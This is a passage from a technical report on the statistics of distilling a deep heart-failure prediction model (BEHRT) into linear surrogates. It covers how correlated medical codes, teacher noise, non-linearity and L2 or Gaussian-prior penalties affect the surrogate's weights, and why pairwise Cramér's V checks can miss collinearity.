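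Clinical simulations show the same pattern. *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* (Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated data based on 740 people who had received radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. The models predicted dry mouth or swallowing problems, largely from the radiation doses to nearby organs. Increasing the correlation between inputs, from a median VIF of 5 or 7 to one of 43, did not affect AUROC or calibration. In ordinary logistic regression, however, it moved the weights further from their true values and made their signs less consistent across simulated datasets.

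Wrong weights could harm patients, because hospitals use such models to plan treatment. If an organ's weight is wrongly zero or negative, the planning process may direct radiation towards it. The finding about accuracy also depends on new patients having the same correlations as the training patients. A model that has divided the weight wrongly between two correlated inputs can become inaccurate when those inputs stop occurring together.

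The heart-failure student's AUROC of 0.94 is therefore no evidence that it divided the weight correctly between correlated codes.

### Learning from an exactly linear teacher

In distillation, the target $y$ is the teacher's prediction, which, unlike patients' outcomes, can be free of noise. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, prove that if the teacher is linear and its predictions are noise-free, a linear student recovers the teacher's weights exactly from any sample in which no input is an exact linear combination of the others. Even a correlation of 0.999 does not distort the weights, because there is no error to magnify. When they trained students on repeated resamples of Boston house-price data labelled by such a teacher, the students were identical.

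The same is true of a logistic student trained on a logistic teacher's probabilities. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match, and only the teacher's weights make them match for every patient. Distillation could therefore give much more stable weights than regression on outcomes. But BEHRT is not linear and its predictions are stochastic. Li and colleagues also trained their student on the outcomes, which reintroduces sampling noise.

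### Noise in the teacher's predictions

Cui and Pei also analyse teachers whose answers vary. If independent noise with variance $\sigma_T^2$ is added to a linear teacher's predictions, the student's weights have the covariance matrix

$$\text{Var}(\hat c) = \sigma_T^2\,(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

where $X$ is the table of inputs with one row per patient. This is the usual regression formula with the teacher's noise in place of the noise in the outcomes. For two standardised inputs, each weight has a variance of $\sigma_T^2/(n(1-r^2))$, so the VIF multiplies the teacher's noise too.

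They prove that the spread between the predictions of separately trained linear students is proportional to $\sigma_T^2$. To check this, they trained 1,000 students at each of several noise levels on the house-price data. The spread grew roughly in proportion to the noise for linear students and faster for small neural networks. Averaging $k$ independent answers from the teacher for each input divides the variance by $k$, and even two answers made a large difference.

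Their measure concerns predictions, though, and the spread between weights can behave differently. For new patients who resemble the training patients, the formula gives an average prediction variance of about $\sigma_T^2E/n$, where $E$ is the number of inputs, because the correlation cancels out. Students can therefore predict nearly the same risk for every patient but divide the weight differently between two correlated codes.

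This matters for BEHRT, whose predictions vary from run to run. Li and colleagues' diagram of the training process shows the student learning from a single sampled prediction rather than an average over runs. They don't mention whether training drew a new sample on each pass through the data, which would have had much the same effect as averaging. BEHRT's noise also doesn't quite fit the theorem, because it is larger for high-risk patients and some of it comes from the random embeddings of codes. If a whole batch of patients shares one draw of the diuretic embedding, that draw disturbs the predictions for all the diuretic users in the batch together, so the error averages out over batches rather than over patients.

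With a training set this large, independent noise would still have little effect. Suppose, for illustration, that BEHRT's log-odds varied by 0.5 from run to run. At a VIF of 8.6, this noise would give a linear student's weight a standard error of about 0.02 for an event that 1% of patients have, and about 0.07 for an event that 0.1% have.

### What a non-linear teacher does

Write the teacher's output, on the log-odds scale, as

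$$f(x) = \beta \cdot x + g(x)$$

Here $\beta$ contains the weights that someone would like to recover, and $g$ is everything else in the output, such as interactions between events. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, give the general formula for the best linear fit to any function. Applied to this teacher, with $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the inputs, it gives the student's weights as

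$$c = \beta + \Sigma^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(x, g)$$

With two inputs, let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their covariances with $g$. The earlier algebra applies again, and the difference between the two weights shifts by

$$\frac{g_1 - g_2}{1-r}$$

A gap of 0.02 between $g_1$ and $g_2$ shifts the difference between the two weights by 0.05 at $r = 0.6$, by 0.33 at $r = 0.94$, and by 2 at $r = 0.99$. This shift does not depend on the number of patients. A larger sample brings the student closer to the best linear fit, but the weights of that fit already differ from $\beta$.

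The earlier example of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have both a diagnosis and its usual drug and four have only one of the two, shows how this can happen. Suppose three of the four have only the diagnosis and one has only the drug, and the teacher adds 0.8 to the log-odds when both codes are present and nothing otherwise, so it treats the codes identically. A linear student fitted to the teacher's log-odds by least squares gives the drug a weight of 0.60 and the diagnosis a weight of 0.20. It matches the teacher to within 0.01 for 996 of the 1,000 patients. If three patients had only the drug and one had only the diagnosis, the two weights would swap. A million patients in the same proportions would give the same weights.

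*To interact or not to interact* examines this effect in general. When a regression leaves out an interaction, the weights of the separate inputs absorb part of it. In its simulations, the absorbed part exactly cancelled an input's own effect at some interaction strengths, so an input that mattered got a weight of zero.

In the drug example, the student's weight of 0.20 for the diagnosis is an average of two effects. Adding the diagnosis raises the teacher's log-odds by 0.8 in patients on the drug and does not change them in other patients. The first effect counts for 25% of the average and the second for 75%, because one patient on the drug lacks the diagnosis and three patients not on the drug have it. In *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, Kunievsky (2025) proves that the weight for a continuous input is also an average of local effects, provided the inputs are linearly related to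 each other. Angrist and Krueger (1999) showed something similar for discrete inputs.

Two yes-or-no inputs always have a linear relationship, so the drug example meets Kunievsky's condition, but there is no reason to expect 1,893 codes to meet it. When they don't, the weight shrinks towards zero and is also biased by the part of the relationship between inputs that a linear model misses. Even when the condition holds, the weight emphasizes patients whose other codes leave the event uncertain, and these patients may be far from typical.

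The factor $1/(1-r)$ somewhat exaggerates the danger for medical codes. If two codes are equally common, the shift in the difference between their weights equals the average of $g$ among patients with only the first code, minus its average among patients with only the second. The shift therefore can't exceed the range of $g$, however high the correlation. As $r$ rises, the codes share more of their patients, and the gap between $g_1$ and $g_2$ usually shrinks. But how the weight is divided still depends entirely on the few patients who have only one of the codes. Someone with a heart drug but no heart diagnosis may be taking the drug for another condition, or may have an incomplete record.

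In *Multicollinearity and Model Misspecification*, Winship and Western (2016) accept that larger samples solve the problem of large standard errors. But they argue that near-collinearity can also turn a small mistake in the model into a large change in the weights if the inputs are even slightly correlated with what the model leaves out. They propose a Bayesian method that assumes a range of plausible values for that correlation, so that its intervals also reflect uncertainty about the model.

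If the student's only input is the multi-hot vector, $g$ includes any effect that the order, timing or repetition of events has on BEHRT's output. Li and colleagues' student also contains an LSTM, which can fit some of $g$, so the formula describes a purely linear student better than theirs.

Omitting an input causes the same kind of error. In one set of simulations, van der Lubbe and colleagues used six equally correlated inputs and left out one with a true weight of 3. By the standard formula for omitted variables, the weight they were tracking, whose true value was 2, should then settle at about 2.3 when the VIF is 1.1 and about 2.6 when it is 50, whatever the sample size. They conclude that researchers should rarely drop an input just to lower the VIF, contrary to the traditional advice that Sidebotham and Jones give.

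Non-linearity also makes the weights depend on which patients are in the dataset. Buja and colleagues show that the best linear fit changes with the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true function is non-linear. Two hospitals that distil the same BEHRT model into linear models could therefore get different weights, even if each had unlimited records of its own patients and neither made an error.

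### What a large sample does cure

Li and colleagues had 473,394 training patients, of whom about 8.3% developed heart failure. For an ordinary logistic regression on the outcomes, the standard error of an event's weight is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{VIF}}{n\,q(1-q)\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of patients with the event and $p$ is the share who develop heart failure. The figures below are illustrative calculations from this formula, not results from the study.

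| Share of patients with the event | Number of patients | Standard error at VIF 1 | Standard error at VIF 8.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,734 | 0.053 | 0.155 |
| 0.1% | 473 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

For the more common event, sampling noise is a modest problem even at a VIF of 8.6. A 95% confidence interval would run from the estimated odds ratio divided by 1.36 to the estimate multiplied by 1.36. For the rarer event at the same VIF, the factor is 2.6, so an event that truly doubled the odds of heart failure could easily appear to have no effect. The interval is this wide because, among nearly half a million patients, only about 39 with the rarer event would be expected to develop heart failure.

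The formula assumes that every patient has the same 8.3% risk. Most have a much lower risk and a few have a much higher one, which tends to make the standard errors larger than the formula gives. Distillation reduces them. Outcomes made up only half of each training target in Li and colleagues' study, so with a perfectly accurate, noise-free teacher the standard errors would be about half as large. However, the teacher, BEHRT, was trained on the same patients, and its errors can carry over to the student.

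Standard errors from the usual formulas can also be wrong when the true relationship is non-linear. Using data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues compared them with standard errors from a bootstrap, which refits the model to many random resamples of the data. The usual standard error was too small for the percentage of industrial land (0.32, against 0.58 from the bootstrap) and too large for median income (0.19 against 0.11). Resampling patients would give a more reliable standard error for a surrogate's weights. It would measure how much the weights vary around the best linear fit, but not how far that fit is from $\beta$.

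## Does a low Cramér's V show that correlation is harmless?

A low Cramér's V between two events rules out a large loss of precision in their weights caused by that pair alone. But several other events together could still predict one of them. V is also low whenever one event is much rarer than the other, even if the rare one never occurs without the common one. Both situations are likely in medical records, so the check in the heart-failure study supports a narrower conclusion than the study's own.

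### The 19 pairs

Li and colleagues calculated V for every pair of events in a random sample of 100,000 training patients. The 1,898 events form 1,800,253 pairs, and V was above 0.6 for only 19. (The study lists 1,893 codes, and the other five events may be special symbols, such as the marker between visits.) Because of this count and the Gaussian prior, they decided not to worry about correlation.

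Their table gives codes without names. The diagnosis codes come from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and the medication codes follow the sections of the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard British reference on medicines. Here are eight of the pairs with names added. The last column gives the VIF each pair would produce if no other events were involved.

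| Codes | Meaning | V | VIF from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B37.3 and N77.1 | Vaginal thrush; vaginal inflammation due to an infection | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| L40.5 and M07.3 | Psoriasis with joint disease; psoriatic joint disease | 0.92 | 6.5 |
| M51.1 and G55.1 | Disc disorder affecting a nerve root; nerve root compressed by a disc | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| 0602 and E03.9 | Thyroid drugs; underactive thyroid | 0.74 | 2.2 |
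| D57.0 and D57.1 | Sickle-cell anaemia with and without crisis | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 0601 and E11.9 | Diabetes drugs; type 2 diabetes | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 1103 and H10.3 | Eye drops for infections; acute conjunctivitis | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 1306 and L70.0 | Acne drugs; acne | 0.62 | 1.6 |

Each of the top three pairs is one illness recorded under two codes. ICD-10 has two codes for some conditions, one for the underlying disease and one for how it affects a particular organ, and coders may enter both. Eight of the 19 pairs match a disease with its treatment. Another six contain only medication codes, some with numbers outside the BNF's drug chapters. The codes outside those chapters may be for supplies such as blood-sugar test strips, since two of them are paired with diabetes drugs.

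The check is somewhat reassuring. At a V of 0.6, a weight's standard error is 25% larger than it would be without the correlation, and for all but 19 of the 1.8 million pairs, the pair's correlation alone increases it by no more than that. For 16 of the 19, the increase is at most 63%, and the other three, which are double-coded illnesses, exceed it. The check would also have caught the earlier example, in which only four patients in 1,000 have the diagnosis without the drug or the drug without the diagnosis, because the V for that pair is 0.98.

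A simple remedy for double-coded illnesses is to merge their codes. The two thrush codes, for example, could become one event. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, similarly suggests combining two achievement tests used to predict students' grades. If both tests stay in the model, the weight of each describes the effect of achievement with achievement held fixed, which makes little sense. Li and colleagues don't describe merging or removing any of the 32 codes in their table, so those codes presumably kept separate weights.

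None of the 19 pairs includes a code for a heart or circulatory disease or for a cardiovascular drug. Hypertension, atrial fibrillation, diuretics and anticoagulants are all missing, though one would expect these codes to matter most for predicting heart failure. Their weights may be safe, but their absence from the list doesn't show that, because V can be low even when the dependence is strong if drugs treat several conditions and conditions are treated with several drugs, as is often the case in heart disease.

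### How Cramér's V works

V starts from the chi-squared statistic, which compares the number of patients in each cell of a table with the number expected if the two variables were unrelated. MathWorld's *Cramér's V* gives the general formula:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of rows and columns. Each event is either present or absent, so the table is $2 \times 2$ and $V = \sqrt{\chi^2/n}$.

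Suppose that among 100,000 patients, 5,000 have a certain diagnosis, 4,000 take a certain drug and 3,000 have both:

| | Drug | No drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| No diagnosis | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

If the two were unrelated, 5% of the 4,000 drug users would have the diagnosis, which is 200 people. The observed count is 2,800 higher. Because the totals are fixed, the other three cells also differ from their expected counts (4,800, 3,800 and 91,200) by 2,800. So

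$$\chi^2 = 2{,}800^2\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{4{,}800}+\frac{1}{3{,}800}+\frac{1}{91{,}200}\right) \approx 42{,}982, \qquad V = \sqrt{0.4298} \approx 0.66$$

The ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables has its own name, the phi coefficient. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the four cells, read row by row,

$$\varphi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

This also gives 0.66 here, because V is the absolute value of phi in any 2×2 table. Every cell differs from its expected count by $\pm(ad-bc)/n$, and substituting that into the chi-squared formula gives $\chi^2 = n\varphi^2$. V can therefore replace $r$ in the two-input formulas for the variance of a weight. This pair would have a VIF of $1/(1-0.43)$, or about 1.75.

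### When several events predict one

The strongest pairwise correlation only sets a minimum for an event's VIF. If an event has a correlation of 0.3 with each of ten mutually uncorrelated events, those ten together explain 90% of its variance ($10 \times 0.3^2$), and its VIF is 10.

Take a drug that doctors prescribe for $k$ different diagnoses. Suppose that each diagnosis occurs in a small share $q$ of patients, that nobody has two of them, and that patients take the drug if and only if they have one. The entry for the drug then always equals the sum of the entries for the diagnoses. Adding 5 to the drug's weight and subtracting 5 from the weight of every diagnosis leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the weights. Yet the V between the drug and each diagnosis is

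$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1-kq}{k(1-q)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

That is about 0.71 for two diagnoses, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. With three or more diagnoses, no pair would appear in a table that lists only values above 0.6.

Real prescribing follows diagnoses less exactly, but the problem remains in a milder form. Suppose three such diagnoses each occur in 1% of patients, and 95% of patients with any of them take the drug, as do 0.1% of everyone else. V is then 0.55 between the drug and each diagnosis, and 0.01 between any two diagnoses. But the drug's VIF is 12, so the standard error of its weight is about 3.5 times what it would be without the correlation. A VIF calculated from the highest pairwise V alone would be only 1.4.

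Li and colleagues' published values can't rule this out even for the codes in their table. Medication code 7408 has a V of 0.79 with 7409 and 0.60 with 7411. The table doesn't list the pair 7409 and 7411, so their V must be about 0.6 or lower. If all three correlations are positive, the VIF of 7408 from these two codes would be 2.8 if their V is 0.6, and 5.8 if it is 0.2. The less 7409 and 7411 overlap, the better they jointly predict 7408, so a low V for one pair can mean a higher VIF for another code.

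The study's coding makes such many-to-one matches common. Diagnosis codes are narrow, but a medication code covers a whole section of the BNF. For example, the bronchodilator section includes drugs for both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Li and colleagues report that their results did not support a link between asthma and heart failure, although earlier epidemiological work had found some evidence for one. This may be because the codes for bronchodilators and inhaled steroids took over part of asthma's weight. The table of pairs contains no respiratory codes, so it can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

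### A rare event that always accompanies a common one

Suppose 0.1% of patients have a rare complication, 10% have a common disease, and the complication occurs only in people with the disease. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have both, 9,900 have only the disease, and nobody has only the complication. The complication predicts the disease perfectly, but Cramér's V is 0.095.

V can reach 1 only if both events occur in exactly the same patients. When their frequencies are $p$ and $q$, with $p$ the smaller, its maximum is

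$$V_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}}$$

For two fairly rare events, Cramér's V can exceed 0.6 only if the more common one is less than about 2.8 times as frequent as the rarer one. Any other pair would have passed Li and colleagues' check, however closely related the two events were. Li and colleagues don't publish the frequencies of their codes. If, for illustration, the frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%, about 73% of pairs could not have reached 0.6.

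Correlation hardly affects the precision of the weights in this example, because the VIF is only 1.01. The complication's weight is imprecise because few people have the complication. But correlation does change what that weight means. Suppose a least-squares fit to the teacher's log-odds gives the disease a weight of 0.5 and the complication a weight of 0.2. The 0.2 compares people who have both with people who have only the disease. All patients with the complication have the disease, compared with 9.9% of other patients, a difference of 0.90. Without the disease in the model, the complication's weight would therefore rise by 0.90 times 0.5, to 0.65. Removing the complication instead would change the disease's weight by only 0.01 times 0.2. V is the same in both directions, and its square is the product of the two factors, 0.90 and 0.01.

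Someone who reads 0.2 as the extra risk of patients with the complication would greatly underestimate it, since the model adds 0.7 to their log-odds. Also, no patient in the data has the complication without the disease, so the data don't show how the deep model would respond to the complication alone.

Researchers who study how diseases occur together have known about this limitation for some time. *A Dynamic Network Approach for the Study of Human Phenotypes* (Hidalgo, Blumm and colleagues, 2009) analysed the hospital claims of 13 million Americans aged 65 or over. It reports that phi works well for diseases of similar frequency but underestimates the association between a rare disease and a common one. The paper therefore also uses relative risk, the number of patients with both diseases divided by the number expected by chance. Relative risk is 10 for the complication above, where chance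 alone would give 10 patients with both. But it exaggerates associations between rare diseases and understates those between common ones.

Their map of diseases linked pairs with a phi above 0.06, a tenth of Li and colleagues' cut-off. These weak correlations were clinically informative. Among 946,580 patients with four hospital visits, diagnoses from the last two visits were, in 95.6% of cases, more strongly correlated with those from the first two than expected by chance.

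### Codes with very few patients

A sample of 100,000 patients is large for common codes, but it would include only about ten patients with a code that occurs in 0.01% of patients. If two codes have ten patients each and share six of them, V is 0.60, and one more shared patient raises it to 0.70. Even if 70% of all patients with each code also have the other, a sample with ten patients per code would have about a one-in-three chance of containing six or fewer with both, which would keep the pair out of the table. Using the whole training set would have provided nearly five times as many patients with each code.

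V is also biased. It can't be negative, so chance makes it slightly positive even when two variables are unrelated. Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér's and Tschuprow's*, proposed a correction that mainly subtracts $1/(n-1)$ from $V^2$ for a 2×2 table. With 100,000 patients that is 0.00001, far too little to change which pairs exceed 0.6. In Bergsma's simulations, the correction improved estimates for larger tables but made little difference for 2×2 tables. The correction also can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having ten patients with a code.

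### Checks that detect joint dependence

The direct check is to regress each event on all the others and calculate its VIF. This doesn't require 1,898 separate regressions, because *Collinearity*, by Dormann, Elith and colleagues, notes that the VIFs are the diagonal entries of the inverse of the correlation matrix. The pairwise check had already produced the sizes of all the correlations, so only their signs and the inversion were missing. An ordinary computer can invert a matrix of this size in seconds. If the matrix has no inverse, at least one event is an exact linear combination of others.

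For a logistic model, the calculation should weight each patient by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted risk. Patients whose risk is close to zero, a large group in Li and colleagues' data, contribute little information about the model's weights. Two codes may be more strongly correlated among patients at moderate or high risk than in the sample as a whole.

The VIF shows which events are predictable from others, but not which others predict them. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix can help identify those. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one of several uncorrelated combinations of the inputs. If an eigenvalue is near zero, its combination hardly varies between patients, so the data contain little information about the corresponding combination of weights. Events with large coefficients in that combination have weights that are hard to separate.

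The condition number, which is the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, summarises the whole set of inputs, and condition indices make a similar comparison for each eigenvalue. Dormann and colleagues warn that textbooks disagree about the definitions. The condition number can also be low even when one input has a high VIF. The drug with three diagnoses has a VIF of 12, but the condition number of those four codes is 6.8, below the usual warning level of 10.

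Clinicians might find conditional frequencies easier to use. In the worked table, 75% of patients on the drug have the diagnosis, and 60% of those with the diagnosis take the drug. For the rare complication, the two figures are 100% and 1%, which shows that the relationship is one-sided. Conditional frequencies can also cover groups of codes. In the example with three diagnoses, 97 of every 100,000 patients take the drug but have none of the diagnoses, and 150 have at least one of them but don't take the drug. How the weight is divided between the drug and the diagnoses depends on these 247 patients. A list of weights could include such counts next to each code, though someone would have to choose the groups, for instance by using the VIFs and eigenvalues.

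### Where the cut-offs come from

Li and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.6, which is slightly stricter than the most common cut-off, 0.7. Dormann and colleagues call 0.7 "folk lore" and tested it by comparing how well 23 methods predicted new data. They simulated 4,000 datasets, each with 1,000 cases and 21 continuous inputs, 20 of them in four correlated groups. Dropping inputs until no two had a correlation above 0.7 worked about as well as far more elaborate methods, and they concluded that 0.7 was a reasonable warning level.

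The test by Dormann and colleagues offers little support for a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7 here. They measured errors in predictions, not in weights. A cut-off of 0.4 gave nearly the same results as the higher one, because inputs in the same simulated group were so strongly correlated that both cut-offs removed nearly the same ones. The test also used continuous inputs, which don't have the low maximum that limits V between a rare code and a common one. Dormann and colleagues equate a correlation of 0.7 with a condition number of about 10, but an isolated pair of inputs would need a correlation of 0.98 to reach 10.

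The popular VIF limit of 10 has no firmer basis. O'Brien lists a 1970 paper by Marquardt and several textbooks that give 10 as a guideline, along with authors who prefer 4, 5 or 30. Jeng (2023), in *Why a Variance Inflation Factor of 10 Is Not an Ideal Cutoff*, notes that proposed cutoffs range from 2 to 10 and that none has gained general acceptance.

Like van der Lubbe and colleagues, O'Brien objects that a large sample can offset a high VIF, and he adds that a model that explains more of the outcome can too. In one of his examples, a study of 100 people has a VIF of 1.25, and its model explains 40% of the variance in the outcome. The weight of interest is 3.0 times its standard error. A second study has a VIF of 20, but it includes 397 people and its model explains 90% of the variance. With the other conditions equal, its weight is 3.67 times its standard error, so it is more precise despite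 the much higher VIF.

Li and colleagues came closer to the opposite mistake, treating a low value as proof that correlation is harmless. Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2023), in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?*, argue that a VIF below some limit is not a valid reason to dismiss concerns about collinearity. Leaving a relevant input out of a model lowers the VIFs of the remaining inputs and can also bias their weights, so a low VIF may result from the same omission that biased the weights.

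A follow-up paper, *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (Kalnins and Praitis Hill, 2024), confirms O'Brien's point that a VIF far above the usual limits can be harmless, but only if the regression is perfectly specified. A linear surrogate of BEHRT can't meet that condition, because BEHRT is not linear.

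## Does a Gaussian prior or an L2 penalty solve the problem?

An L2 penalty, or the equivalent Gaussian prior, gives correlated events a single, steadier set of weights by pulling those weights towards each other, even if the deep model uses only one of the events. In the heart-failure study, the prior was probably too weak to change the weights of common events much, but strong enough to largely determine how weight was split among rare, closely correlated events.

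Li and colleagues give the prior as their second reason for not worrying about correlation, after the low number of correlated pairs. In their appendix, they write that they trained the weights by "variational inference with standard Gaussian prior", and that this is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty.

### From a prior to a penalty

An L2 penalty is a term added to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Hoerl and Kennard introduced regression with this penalty, called ridge regression, in 1970 to deal with correlated inputs. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the name refers to the long, flat trough that correlation creates in the least-squares loss. Along the trough, one weight can rise while another falls with almost no change in the loss, but adding the penalty gives the trough a clear lowest point.

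To get from a prior to this penalty, assume that before anyone sees the data, each weight $w_j$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of the weights given the data is the log-probability of the data given the weights, plus the log of the prior, plus a constant. The log of a normal density is $-w_j^2/(2\tau^2)$ plus another constant. The most probable weights are therefore the ones that minimize

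$$-\log p(Y \mid X, w) + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

The second term is an L2 penalty, and a smaller $\tau$ makes it heavier. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) states the same equivalence for the most probable weights of a neural network. In linear regression with normal noise, it also holds for the posterior mean of the weights, because the posterior is normal and its mean is therefore its most probable point. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) gives the size of the penalty in this case as the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

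Li and colleagues describe the prior as a standard Gaussian, which would mean $\tau = 1$, but their methods section gives $\tau = 0.374$, which makes the penalty 7.1 times heavier. In an ordinary logistic regression, a prior with $\tau = 0.374$ amounts to assuming that 95% of events multiply the odds of heart failure by between 0.48 and 2.1. With $\tau = 1$, the range would be 0.14 to 7.1. They probably used 0.374, the more specific figure, and "standard" may just be loose wording. They don't explain how they chose 0.374. It may have come from an automatic search for settings that predict well, since *Deep Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Uncertainty Estimation in Electronic Health Records* reports that the group chose other settings of the BEHRT models that way.

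### What variational training adds

The student doesn't have one most probable set of weights. Li and colleagues used a mean-field approximation, which gives each weight its own normal distribution, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, and treats the weights as independent of one another. For such distributions, the Kullback–Leibler term in the training loss is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_j \left[\frac{\mu_j^2}{2\tau^2} + \frac{s_j^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{1}{2} + \ln\frac{\tau}{s_j}\right]$$

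The first part is the same L2 penalty, applied to the means. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals, 2017) describes this term as a form of weight decay, another name for an L2 penalty. The rest depends only on $s_j$. It is zero when $s_j$ equals $\tau$ and grows as $s_j$ moves away in either direction, so it keeps training from reducing the distributions to single points.

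Variational training also averages the data-fit loss over random draws of the weights. In linear regression, this average splits exactly into the loss at the means and a separate term for the spreads, so the means equal the ridge weights. In logistic regression, the means and spreads affect each other in the loss, so the match is only approximate.

The most probable weights under a Gaussian prior are therefore the same as the weights from the matching L2 penalty. The posterior means are also the same in linear regression, but only roughly the same for a logistic student. The Bayesian fit also gives spreads $s_j$, which ridge regression doesn't provide, but whether they measure uncertainty reliably is a separate question. None of this helps divide the weight correctly between two correlated events, so whether a Gaussian prior solves the problem depends on what an L2 penalty can do.

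### How the penalty acts on correlated inputs

Take two standardized inputs with correlation $r$, whose covariances with the target are $a_1$ and $a_2$. Ridge regression minimizes the average squared error plus $k(c_1^2 + c_2^2)$, where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$c_1 + c_2 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{1 + r + k}, \qquad c_1 - c_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{1 - r + k}$$

These are the least-squares formulas with $k$ added to both divisors. At $r = 0.94$, the divisor for the sum is 1.94, so adding $k = 0.1$ hardly changes it. The divisor for the difference is 0.06, and adding 0.1 makes it nearly three times as large.

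Hastie gives the general rule for any number of inputs, in terms of their uncorrelated combinations, called principal components. If a combination has variance $d$, ridge regression multiplies the weight along it by

$$\frac{d}{d+k}$$

The L2 penalty removes most of the weight from combinations of inputs that hardly vary between patients, and little from those that vary a lot. For two inputs, the combinations are their sum and difference, which have $d = 1 + r$ and $d = 1 - r$ respectively when scaled to unit length.

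Suppose a teacher's output is exactly the first of two inputs, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. The inputs have a correlation of 0.94, and the data are unlimited and noise-free.

| Penalty $k$ | Share of the sum kept | Share of the difference kept | First weight | Second weight | Correlation between student and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 86% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.9997 |
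| 0.1 | 95% | 38% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 11% | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.989 |
| 5 | 28% | 1% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.986 |

The teacher's weight on the second input is zero, but at $k = 0.1$ the student's is 0.29. The student's predictions still correlate almost perfectly with the teacher's, so comparing predictions would hardly reveal the error. The penalty causes the entire error. Cui and Pei proved that without a penalty, a linear student would exactly recover the weights of a noise-free linear teacher.

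As $k$ grows, the two weights become proportional to $a_1$ and $a_2$, which here are 1 and 0.94. A very strong penalty therefore reduces the surrogate to a list of one-at-a-time associations, the same information as comparing patients with and without each event and ignoring everything else. For unstandardized 0/1 events, the list would also favour common events, because the covariance of an event with the target is $q(1-q)$ times the difference in the average target between patients with and without it, where $q$ is the share of patients who have it.

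The penalty can also reverse a sign. Suppose a disease raises the teacher's output by 0.5 and its usual treatment lowers it by 0.3, again with a correlation of 0.94. Once $k$ exceeds about 0.21, the treatment's weight becomes positive. At $k = 0.5$, the weights are 0.12 for the disease and 0.04 for the treatment, which makes a protective treatment look slightly harmful.

### What the penalty does for noise

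The argument for the penalty is that it makes weights estimated from real, noisy data more precise. With 100 patients, a noise variance of 1 and $r = 0.94$, a penalty of $k = 0.1$ reduces the standard error of each weight from 0.29 to 0.12. If both correct weights are 0.5, ridge regression gives 0.475 for each on average, a negligible bias.

If the correct weights are 1 and 0, the same penalty produces the same error reliably. The second weight averages 0.29 with a standard error of 0.12, so it would be positive in more than 99% of samples. Without the penalty, it would average zero and be positive in half of them. The ridge weights vary less than the unpenalized weights, but their mean squared error is higher in this case. Whether the penalty helps depends on whether the two inputs matter about equally, which is hard to tell from strongly correlated data.

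The penalty also limits the distortion that comes from a non-linear teacher. The shift in the difference between two weights, which was $(g_1 - g_2)/(1-r)$ without a penalty, becomes

$$\frac{g_1 - g_2}{1 - r + k}$$

At $r = 0.99$, a gap of 0.02 between $g_1$ and $g_2$ shifts the difference between the two weights by 2 without a penalty, but by only 0.18 with $k = 0.1$. The penalty is useful here because adding more patients would not reduce the shift. However, it also shrinks genuine differences between the weights by the same factor.

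### Made-up patients

Hastie shows that ridge regression gives the same weights as ordinary least squares on the same data plus one extra point per input, which helps explain where the division of weight comes from. Each extra point has a nonzero value for its own input, zero for all the others, and a target of zero. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) traces a similar interpretation, which uses "fictitious observations", to Marquardt in 1970. The paper describes ridge regression as a popular if questionable approach to what is essentially a problem with the data.

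When two codes nearly always occur together, these invented records are like patients who have only one of them. The real data contain few such patients, so the invented records can outweigh them.

The earlier example of 1,000 patients, three with only the diagnosis and one with only the drug, shows the effect. The teacher in that example adds 0.8 to the log-odds only when both codes are present. For comparison, a second teacher adds 0.8 for the drug and nothing for the diagnosis. The table gives the weights of a linear student fitted to each teacher's log-odds, first by least squares and then with an L2 penalty, which adds 7 times the sum of the squared weights to the total squared error.

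| Teacher | Drug, no penalty | Diagnosis, no penalty | Drug, with penalty | Diagnosis, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both codes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Uses only the drug | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

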